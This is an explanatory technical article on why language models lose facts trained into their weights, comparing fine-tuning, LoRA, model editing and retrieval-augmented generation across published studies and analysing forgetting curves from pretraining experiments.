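# Why language models lose facts learned by weight updates, and how facts supplied in the prompt compare

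## Two ways a model can come to know a fact

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that change during training and stay fixed while the model answers. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

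A language model can answer a factual question correctly for two reasons. Training may have changed its weights so that the right answer is the likely continuation, or the fact may already be in the prompt, the text in front of the model when someone asks. Researchers call facts in the prompt "in-context". When they test the same facts both ways, models usually do better with the facts in the prompt.

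This section illustrates both routes with the invented fact that the engineer Ilse Torvane comes from Tromsø, a town in the far north of Norway. Because the fact is invented, it can't already be in any model's training data.

### Writing the fact into the weights

In training, the sentence becomes a string of small prediction exercises. How much probability does the model give "Torvane" after "Ilse"? How much does it give "Tromsø" after "Ilse Torvane comes from"? The shortfalls add up to a single number, the loss. For one text, the standard next-word loss, which Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, also use, is

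L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, xₜ₊₁ is the word that actually came next, and x₁ … xₜ are the words before it. If the model gives "Tromsø" a probability of one in a thousand, that word adds about 6.9 to the loss. At one in two it adds about 0.7, and at certainty nothing.

The training program then calculates the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient update moves every weight a small step the other way:

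θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. After one such step "Tromsø" is somewhat more probable in that place. After enough of them it is the model's answer.

The formula changes whichever weights influenced the prediction, rather than setting some aside for Torvane the way a database would add a new line. The same weights help produce the answers to many other questions. The loss for this sentence has no term for those answers, so it doesn't reflect any damage the update does to them.

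Pretraining and fine-tuning both work this way. Pretraining starts from random weights and applies the next-word loss to an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is any further training of the resulting model on a smaller dataset. It is usually called continued pretraining when the data are plain documents, such as an encyclopedia article about Torvane, and the objective stays the same. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses questions paired with example answers, and computes the loss on the answers.

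LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers training can change. As *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) describes it, the original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and the model computes with W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and training updates only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable numbers for the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3. Freezing W₀ does not by itself protect the model's ability to answer what it could before, because the model now computes every answer with W₀ + BA.

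Direct model editing makes one change to a particular weight matrix, calculated to add a single association, instead of a long series of updates. Unlike supplying the fact in the prompt, this method depends on a theory of where the model stores facts.

### Supplying the fact in the prompt

The simplest way to supply a fact is to paste a sentence stating it above the question. When there are too many documents to paste, a search step selects which to include. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this combination of searching and pasting retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a vector, a second network turned the question into a vector, and the inner product of the two was the passage's relevance score. The system fetched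 the highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training), joined them to the question, and passed the combined text to a language model that wrote the answer.

For Torvane, the search would return the passage that names her hometown, and the model would then predict the word after "comes from" with "Tromsø" a few lines earlier in the prompt. No loss or gradient is computed, so the weights don't change, and removing the passage leaves the model as it was before the search.

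Lewis and colleagues first trained their system's question encoder and answer-writing model on example questions. This taught the system to work with passages, but its facts could still be changed afterwards without further training. They showed this by replacing an older copy of Wikipedia with a newer one and asking who led various countries. When the copy and the leaders were from the same year, the system answered 70% and 68% of the questions correctly for the two years. When the years didn't match, it answered 12% and 4% correctly.

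A retrieval system's correct answers do not always come from the passages it retrieves, because the model can still use facts stored in its weights. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that a system of this kind answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

### How weights hold a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and hold about two-thirds of the weights. Both kinds operate on hidden states, which are vectors of numbers that each represent one position at one layer.

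Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer has the form of a lookup:

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

The layer compares the hidden state x with each key, a row of the matrix K. A function f turns the matches into coefficients. The layer then multiplies each value, a row of the matrix V, by its coefficient and outputs the sum. On this interpretation, the hidden state after "Ilse Torvane comes from" represents a person and a relation. It matches certain keys, which gives large coefficients to values that raise the probability of "Tromsø".

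A model does not store each fact in its own slot. In the 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined, each layer had 4,096 key-value pairs, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every pair in it, so the prediction came from the combination of pairs. People who inspected a sample of 160 keys found recognisable patterns for each, such as text about television programmes or phrases ending in a time range, but these topics and turns of phrase are much broader than a fact such as a person's hometown.

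Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) provided more direct evidence on facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements and recorded its hidden states. They then scrambled the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer, and restored one original hidden state at a time to see which ones raised it again. The strongest early effect appeared in the middle layers at the last token of the name. Restoring the output of the feed-forward layers there raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

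Their editing method, ROME, puts the idea to use. To make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, it finds the key k that the name produces and a value that leads to "Paris", and changes one matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to the gap between the wanted value and the value W now returns, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is good evidence that a change at that spot can install an answer, but an edit cannot show whether ordinary training puts facts there.

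Researchers also differ over what the key contains. Meng and colleagues treat it as the subject alone and fold the relation into the value. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, treat it as the name together with the attribute in question. A three-step account from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, partly reconciles the two views. Early feed-forward layers first add many attributes of the person to the name's hidden state. The relation then reaches the last position in the sentence. Finally, attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, extract the matching attribute from the enriched name. The researchers saw this pattern in about 70% of predictions.

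Ravfogel and colleagues describe a mechanism even less like a lookup table. In their small transformers, trained on artificial facts, each subject's vector was a blend of its attributes, and the feed-forward layer selected the attribute that matched the relation. When they froze that layer and supplied suitably built vectors for a new set of facts, the model answered correctly without further training, which a table of memorised facts could not do. If large models work this way too, learning about Torvane mostly means changing how the model represents her name. She would still have no weights of her own, because the layers that build the representation of a multi-token name also process every other name.

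### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem with shared weights is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Once it had mastered them, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was 0%.

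McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. The more common name now is catastrophic forgetting, which means a large loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training only on new material. People forget too, but in the human experiments used for comparison, they forgot old word pairs gradually as they learned new ones. French attributes the network's abrupt loss to its single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to new cases.

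Later work found that some networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned the old material very quickly, so part of it must have survived, although in other cases the loss was more thorough. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2021) repeated the 1989 experiment with a network whose 16 adjustable numbers could express the rule for adding binary digits and carrying. Training on the twos then improved its performance on the ones. The network that failed in 1989 was memorising sums one by one, when a rule would have covered them all. Networks can't avoid forgetting arbitrary facts this way, because no rule connects the name Ilse Torvane to Tromsø.

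### Consolidation, and four failures behind one wrong answer

A trained fact is consolidated if the model can still recall and use it after later training on other material. Recalling a fact means stating it when asked, and using it means drawing a conclusion that was not in the training text, such as that Torvane comes from a town north of the Arctic Circle. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test close to this definition, in which a 4-billion-weight model is trained on twenty invented facts one after another. As later facts are added, the model answers questions about the earlier ones that require it to recall, paraphrase, apply or combine facts.

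A model that doesn't meet this standard may answer "Bergen" when asked about Torvane. This error has four possible causes, which require different fixes.

The model may never have learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for such cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the source text, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually gave the right answer, either by continuing the text or by replying to a direct question. They counted it as known only if the model also did well on four questions without that text, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. Encoding depended heavily on model size. The smallest Gemma3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to encode 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro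 encoded 95–98%, but they failed the four-question test on between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered without reasoning step by step first, and on 11–12% when they did reason.

So when a large model fails to recall an encyclopedia fact, the less likely explanation is that the fact is missing from its weights. This result may not hold for a fact recently fine-tuned into a model, because Wikipedia's facts tend to recur across pretraining text, and a hundred or so words of the original article are a generous hint.

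The model may instead have learned the fact and then gradually forgotten it. Detecting this requires tracking the model during training with a finer measure than right-or-wrong scoring. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a method that inserts passages about fictional entities into pretraining and follows the log-probability of the facts (the logarithm of the probability the model gives them) step by step. Retention is the share of the gain that remains some number of steps after the peak. If the log-probability of "Tromsø" rises from −7 to −3 and falls back to −6, the model has kept a quarter of what it gained. It may well answer "Bergen" before and after, in which case right-or-wrong scoring would show no change.

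A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it in response to the usual question, even though another approach brings it out. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90.0% of the answers. Some of this effect comes from scoring that required an exact match, and because the sample contained only failures, it cannot show how common the problem is. Palit and colleagues trained a model on new facts and saw recall of certain old ones collapse, then partly return as the training continued. The model had not been shown the old facts again, so its weights must have held them throughout. Psychologists have long made the same distinction between what is stored in a person's memory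 and what that person can retrieve.

Last, the model may be able to recite the fact but not use it. It completes "Ilse Torvane comes from" with "Tromsø", and in another conversation places Tromsø north of the Arctic Circle, but answers incorrectly when asked whether Torvane comes from north of the Arctic Circle. A test built from the training sentence misses this failure. Putting that sentence in the prompt and asking the question again can reveal it. If the model then answers correctly, it had the geographical knowledge and could do the reasoning, so the problem is in how the weights store the fact.

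## How accuracy compares when the same facts are trained in or retrieved

Researchers usually compare training with retrieval by taking documents that a model has not seen, training one copy of the model on them, and giving a second copy passages from them in the prompt. Both copies then answer the same questions. The copy given the passages has usually been much more accurate, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers trained the other copy and scored its answers.

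### Recent events and obscure people

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested three models, each with about 7 billion weights, on events in the United States from August to November 2023, which were too recent to be in the models' pretraining data. They collected Wikipedia articles about the events, GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the articles, and 910 questions remained after a manual check. The researchers continued pretraining one copy of each model on the articles, for at most five passes. For another copy, a search program added up to five passages from the articles to the prompt. The researchers counted the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer.

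Without training or retrieval, Mistral-7B answered 48.1% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, but a model can use older knowledge to rule out some options. Continued pretraining raised the score to 50.4%, or to 58.8% with ten paraphrases of every passage added to the training text. Retrieval raised it to 87.5%.

Training lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%. With retrieved passages, the trained model scored 32.6%, compared with 58.5% for the untrained model. The passages supplied the facts, so missing facts can't explain the trained model's low score. Training probably harmed its ability to use a passage or to choose between options.

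These questions suited retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each one from a passage in the searchable collection. The researchers also tested five exam subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, where pretraining had already covered much of the material. Retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons on these subjects, but by smaller margins. On anatomy questions without worked examples, Mistral-7B scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after continued pretraining and 68.1% with retrieval.

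Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, tested obscure facts rather than recent ones, using simple questions such as where a little-known person was born. For each person or thing in the test, they took the opening summary of its Wikipedia page. A language model wrote questions and answers from these summaries, and the researchers trained models on these questions and answers with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. For retrieval, they put the same summary directly into the prompt, so search errors had almost no effect.

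On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, Mistral-7B answered 21.5% correctly before fine-tuning, 30.7% after it, and 80.3% with the right summary in the prompt instead. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, barely improved with fine-tuning (32.5% to 32.8%) but reached 81.3% with the summary. When a search program chose the summaries, it ranked the right one first for only 59.4% of the questions, and Mistral's accuracy was 60.1%. That was about 20 points lower than when Mistral was always given the right summary, but still 29 points higher than with fine-tuning.

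The training condition was also at a disadvantage because the prompt contained the whole summary, while the trained model never saw a birthplace if the question-writing model skipped it. Some of the facts that the trained model seemed not to retain may never have been in its training data.

Soudani and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's recall while damaging its ability to read answers from a text. When they trained all 1.6 billion weights of StableLM2, its accuracy on PopQA without passages rose from 17.0% to 25.7%. With the summary in the prompt, however, training lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 32.5%. QLoRA improved recall less, to 21.8%, but accuracy with the summary rose to 82.1%. One plausible reason for the damage is that every training example was only a question and its answer, so the model got no practice finding answers in a text.

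### A result in favour of training

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) found that one kind of training gave higher accuracy than retrieval. The study used more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. The questions are "multi-hop", meaning that each takes two or more facts to answer. The language models GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions from every 200-token piece of text.

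Mistral-7B scored 27.6% with no further training, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. The four conditions ranked in the same order for two versions of Llama 2, which scored 83.2% and 88.4% after supervised fine-tuning.

The supervised model trained on DeepSeek's questions about the same events that GPT-4's test questions covered. Yang and colleagues also gave it a classification head, a small set of new weights that scores the four options directly, and trained this along with the LoRA matrices. The untrained, pretrained and retrieval versions had to assign a high probability to the letter A, B, C or D as the next token. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't establish that question-and-answer training stores facts better than a prompt supplies them.

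So supervised training could have raised the score in at least three ways. It could have taught the model the events. It could have taught the model how to handle the task, which the untrained model seems to have done badly. Its score of 27.6% is barely above guessing, while it scored 48.1% on Ovadia and colleagues' questions when they compared the full text of the options instead of letters. The questions also differed, so the letters may not explain the whole gap. Finally, training could have taught the model regularities in how language models write wrong options, which would help on questions it knew nothing about.

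Results on a second set of questions suggest that much of the 54-point gain on the 2024 events did not come from learning new facts. On QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options each, supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's physics score by 45 points, from 35.4% to 80.6%, even though pretraining had probably covered much of this science already.

A fairer test would train the classifier on questions about half of the events and test it on the other half. If it still scored around 80%, the facts would have contributed little to its score. The test would also give the classifier retrieved passages. Both earlier studies combined supervised training with retrieval, but this one did not. Its 16-point lead over retrieval comes from comparing a model trained for this kind of test with one given three worked examples in its prompt.

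The training setup also gives reason to doubt the low score for continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and LoRA matrices of width 16, on only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. They froze the feed-forward layers, where Meng and colleagues found the strongest early effect on factual recall. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA matrices of width 64 at ten times the learning rate Yang and colleagues used.

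Text preparation may have mattered even more. Yang and colleagues split the articles into 1,000-token chunks, starting a new chunk every 800 tokens, but their training setup cut every sequence to 300 tokens. If that limit applied to these chunks, the model was trained on only three-eighths of the text.

The same LoRA settings did change the supervised model's answers considerably, so they were strong enough to have an effect. Still, a gain of four points is poor evidence of how much continued pretraining can teach. *PASTA* (2026) reports that a training method based on paraphrasing raised accuracy on questions about previously unknown facts from 2% to as much as 82%.

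### Half a million changes in sequence

Keeping a model up to date means adding facts month after month, and a method that works for one batch may fail after several more. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers, by comparing successive copies of Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, between February and July 2024. They then gave the changes to five models in eight batches.

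For retrieval, they stored the questions with their answers and placed the two closest matches in the prompt. For training, they used LoRA with ten passes over each batch. In a variant called merging, they averaged the weights after each batch, using three-quarters of the old weights and one-quarter of the newly trained ones. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the batches, for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

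| Method | Same questions | Reworded | Asked in character, e.g. as a pirate | Two changes combined | Similar facts that had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.3% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| LoRA | 62.8% | 56.3% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% | 47.7% | 58.2% |
| Retrieval | 99.2% | 86.2% | 74.6% | 49.7% | 56.3% |

Retrieval's 99.2% accuracy means little by itself, because the store contained the test questions and their answers word for word. The columns for reworded and in-character questions are more informative, and retrieval beats the better form of training there too, by 26 and 19 points. Its accuracy on reworded questions about older changes declined as the store grew and irrelevant entries crowded the search results, so a retrieval system can seem to forget facts that are still in its store.

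Every method failed on questions that combined two changes. The question "What is the highest point of the country of citizenship of Josef Novak?" does not name the country, so a search for similar questions has little to match with the second fact, the country's highest point. The search found both facts for only about 10% of these questions. Even when it did, the models answered hardly better than with the first fact alone.

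The last column suggests that the training gains may not come entirely from new knowledge. Merging raised accuracy by 18 points on the trained questions, but also by 11 points on similar facts that had not changed. Both gains might come partly from practice with short answers in Wikidata's style. Retrieval also raised accuracy on the unchanged facts, by 9 points, perhaps because the retrieved pairs showed the model what an answer should look like.

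The absolute scores also need caution, and the differences between methods are safer to use. Before any update, the five models scored between 41% and 50% on the changed facts, yet Thede and colleagues count 82% of those facts as unsolved. Both figures could be right if the accuracy measure gives credit for partly correct answers, but they don't define the measure.

Plain LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 changes, but then its accuracy declined, in some cases below that of the original model. Mistral-7B averaged 29.2% on the trained questions, down from 48.8% before training. Merging learned more slowly at first but stayed stable, and overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 changes.

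The direct editing methods did much worse. ROME and two related methods, R-ROME and MEMIT, fell to nearly zero accuracy on Llama 2 within about 250 successive edits. Applying 10,000 edits at once, which MEMIT allows, avoided this collapse, but the edited model was still less accurate than the original. WISE, which stores its changes in a separate set of weights, matched retrieval for fewer than 500 edits and had fallen back to the original model's accuracy by 10,000.

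### What each method costs

In Thede and colleagues' tests, retrieval roughly doubled the time the model took to process a question, because the prompt was longer and the search took time. LoRA added almost no time per question, but it requires training beforehand.

Sturm and colleagues calculated the costs of this trade-off at the carmaker BMW, using car manuals and internal vehicle defect reports. At the mid-2025 prices they list for GPT-4o, indexing the manuals for search cost about 2 cents, while fine-tuning on 13,936 questions about the manuals cost about $13. Each later question cost about 0.46 cents with ten retrieved passages and 0.12 cents with the fine-tuned model, which also gave shorter answers. However, Microsoft Azure charged $1.70 an hour to host a fine-tuned model. On these figures, the fine-tuned model is cheaper per question only above roughly 500 questions an hour.

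Wrong answers cost far more than any of this. Sturm and colleagues calculate the expected cost of getting a correct answer as

C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

where G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of having a person check it, and H the cost of having a person find the answer instead. S is the probability that the system's answer is correct, and R is the probability that the user tries again after a wrong one. They set V at 10 cents and H at $1. If users retry half the time, a system that is right 90% of the time costs about 16 cents per correct answer, and one that is right half the time costs about 47 cents. A saving of a third of a cent on generation disappears in comparison.

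Retrieval had the lowest total cost for this reason. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the manuals produced no statistically detectable change in its accuracy on new questions about them. The defect reports are full of part numbers and abbreviations, and on these a model without fine-tuning cost $1.43 per correct answer, more than having a person do the work alone. A fine-tuned model cost about the same. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct, so any errors in its judgments would affect the exact costs.

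### What these comparisons establish

The evidence favours retrieval over ordinary training on documents or on a set of questions when the facts are new or obscure and a search can find them. Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and it does not show that weights are incapable of holding the facts. Training on large amounts of rewritten text narrows the gap, and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports an 8-billion-weight model that scored a relative 2.6% higher than retrieval on a reading-comprehension test.

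The comparisons also give the two copies different tasks. One copy gets a few relevant passages from a search program, while the other has to store everything before any question is asked. Controlled tests remove the first copy's advantage by putting the whole training set in the prompt.

Comparing a current model's accuracy with search on and off is less informative, because its weights may already hold the answers. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test for web-browsing systems, without web access. This is why the studies of trained facts use recent events, obscure people or private documents.

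These scores don't show whether a model answered wrongly because it never learned the fact, forgot it, can't produce it in the test's format or can't use it. Retrieval would probably correct any of these four failures.

Some of the results hint at a cause. The shortened texts in Yang and colleagues' training suggest that the model never learned some facts. The decline of plain LoRA over eight batches looks like forgetting. Llama 2's poor score with the right passages in its prompt suggests that it had trouble producing answers. Thede and colleagues come closest to separating recall from use, since they asked for the changed facts in several wordings and in combination. But they report averages over whole sets of questions, which can't show whether a model that failed to combine two facts could have recalled each of them. A score taken only after training also can't distinguish a fact that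 the model never learned from one that it forgot.

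## How a fact gains probability at each exposure and fades in between

When a language model trains on a text that states a fact, the probability it assigns to that fact usually jumps. The probability then falls while the model trains on other texts. Repetition helps only if enough of each gain remains at the next exposure.

### Invented passages in a real training run

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* describes an experiment with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish saved copies from many points in pretraining, along with the training data in its original order. The researchers resumed pretraining from copies that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Every update used a batch of 2,048 texts, or about 4 million tokens. For certain updates, the researchers replaced part of the batch with passages that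 GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars and its prime minister, Zorgon.

Of the 120 passages, forty appeared ten times with identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another forty followed the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last forty appeared only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

Each passage had 15 test sentences with the last few words removed. Five came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases of those, and five required the model to combine facts from different sentences. One verbatim test stopped after "underwent significant political reform under", and the score was the log-probability the model gave to "Zorgon's leadership".

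An exposure takes several steps to have its full effect, because OLMo's optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) spreads each gradient over later updates. The researchers therefore looked for the highest log-probability, ℓ, in the 50 steps after each exposure. They call the immediate gain from exposure i its effectivity:

E(i) = ℓ(peak after exposure i) − ℓ(just before exposure i)

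The share retained t steps after the last peak is the retainability:

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after last peak) − ℓ(before first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before first exposure)]

R is 1 at the last peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained.

A fact's log-probability rose after every exposure and fell until the next. The gains were largest on verbatim tests and smallest on tests that combined facts. Part of each gain remained at the next exposure, so the gains built up over ten exposures. Identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than reworded ones, even on the tests that combined facts, but the gains from identical copies faded faster. By step 2,000, the passages repeated word for word and the reworded passages had improved by similar amounts.

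### How quickly the gain fades

When the researchers plotted R against the logarithm of t, the points lay close to a straight line. They summarise its slope with a decay constant, a:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but another of their results implies that it must be 10. For identical passages and verbatim tests, they estimate that the line reaches zero at 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be only 61,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of one batch.

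The table gives the results for the 7-billion-weight model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, with the zero points converted from logarithms.

| Passages | Test sentences | Decay constant | Line reaches zero after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Verbatim | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens |
| Identical | Paraphrased | 0.25 | 95 billion tokens |
| Identical | Combining facts | 0.20 | 209 billion tokens |
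| Reworded | Verbatim | 0.21 | 234 billion tokens |
| Reworded | Paraphrased | 0.23 | 87 billion tokens |
| Reworded | Combining facts | 0.15 | 759 billion tokens |

From step 10 to step 1,000, time grows a hundredfold, and the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2. On verbatim tests, the model therefore loses 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 of its peak gain from identical passages and 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 of its peak gain from reworded ones. For identical passages, the fitted line falls from about 85% retained at step 10 to 35% at step 1,000. The model loses as much in the 90 steps from 10 to 100 as in the next 900.

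The researchers call this a power law, but their fitted line loses the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in time, so it eventually reaches zero. A power law, which has the form R = c·t^(−b), never reaches zero because it loses the same percentage of what is left with each tenfold increase. Over the period they measured, the two curves are hard to tell apart. A power law through the same two points gives 54% at step 100, where the line gives 60%. At step 25,000, the power law still gives 19%, while the line gives 0%.

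### The longest useful gap between exposures

The difference matters because the researchers use the zero point to explain why models fail to learn some facts. If a fact comes up again before the line reaches zero, the new gain adds to what is left of the old one. If the gap is longer, each exposure starts from nothing, and more training at that rate will not help. The learnability threshold is their name for the longest gap at which gains still accumulate. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 14 times, evenly spaced, in a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens.

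This is an extrapolation, because the researchers followed the passages for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure and the zero point is at 25,000. Small changes in the slope also move the zero point a long way, which is probably why the estimates in the table range from 87 to 759 billion tokens. The researchers warn that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and probably varies with the fact, for instance with how many related facts the training data contain.

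A fact's probability can level off at a low value even if the fact reappears before the model has forgotten it. Suppose each exposure raises the log-probability of "Tromsø" as Ilse Torvane's hometown by 0.5, and 60% of the total gain survives until the next exposure. The total gain just after each exposure is then 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and so on, and it never passes 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. A probability that started at one in a thousand would never rise above about one in 290, however long training continued. To reach one in two, the model would have to keep about 92% of its gain between exposures.

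*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of this balance. Retention depends on the ratio of (1 − d)ηp to d, where p is the chance that a training step includes a pattern, η is the learning rate and d is the rate of forgetting. The model has a soft threshold, so retention weakens gradually as patterns become rarer, and further training only brings it closer to a ceiling. A soft threshold seems a safer reading of the OLMo results than a sharp cutoff, since it doesn't depend on where a fitted line crosses zero.

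*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) measured more directly how much text a fact needs. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and added 10,000 paraphrases of each of four invented passages from the OLMo experiment to the pool of possible training texts. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the answers to questions about the passages, then inserted more paraphrases if the probability was below a rising target and fewer if it was above.

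By the end, the program had used about 0.003% of the training data, or some 6.5 million tokens, on each passage, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this robust acquisition. That is a generous term for a 25% score, though the invented passages had no support from the rest of the training data. The program also kept changing the rate, so a steady rate might require more or less text.

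In another of their experiments, the model saw some test questions with their answers 144 times early in training. About 150 billion tokens later, this exposure still had a small, statistically significant effect on its answers. This suggests that the gain may never reach zero, which would fit a power law better than a straight line. However, the effect also persisted for questions the model had seen only four times, and not for those it had seen an intermediate number of times. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in some other way, so this is weak evidence.

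### Rare facts

A threshold on the gap between exposures would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that models answered a question correctly more often when more pretraining documents mentioned both its subject and its answer, and it presents evidence that the relationship was causal. The correlation held for models with up to 176 billion weights. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on the document count.

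Models have since grown, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that models still fail on rare facts even though average performance has improved. Still, most Wikipedia facts seem to have cleared the threshold for the largest models, whatever it is, since Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded nearly all of those they tested.

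The number of documents is also only a rough guide to whether a model will know something. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion weights on Wikipedia. They had labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage, including mentions by nickname or pronoun. The models correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear in the same passage. During training, they learned frequent facts more than rare ones and also forgot them more, which is less surprising given that a model can forget only what it has learned. The pattern varied between kinds of facts, and the models learned better from passages that named the subject explicitly.

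*Rewriting History* (2025) changed the training data. Adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped models learn it, and removing them generally hindered learning. But models failed to learn some facts despite the additions and learned others despite the removals.

### Learning rate, batch size and model size

The OLMo checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens forgot identical passages more slowly than the two earlier checkpoints. This was because of its learning rate, which developers usually lower as pretraining goes on. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same constant rate, the latest one no longer forgot more slowly.

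*Octen-WebGR* (2026) proposes a more general rule, based on a different task. Its researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to answer a search query with a two-token code for a web page. Like the link between Torvane and Tromsø, many of these pairings have to be memorised. The researchers found that forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates in all the steps after an exposure:

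Λ = ηₜ₊₁ + ηₜ₊₂ + … + η_T

Here t is the step of the exposure and T the last step of training. In one round of training a 4-billion-weight model, the right page usually stayed among the model's top ten answers until Λ reached about 0.29. The model had forgotten half the pairs by the time Λ reached 0.42, and nearly all once it passed 0.56. At the highest learning rate, 0.0001, Λ reaches 0.42 after 4,200 steps. Near the end of training, when the rate is low, many more steps can pass before the model forgets as much.

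This rule roughly fits the OLMo results. The latest copy's learning rate was 2.3 times lower than the middle copy's, so a fact should last about 2.3 times as many steps. For identical passages, the estimated zero point was 2.2 to 3.7 times as far out. The estimates for reworded passages varied too much to be a useful test.

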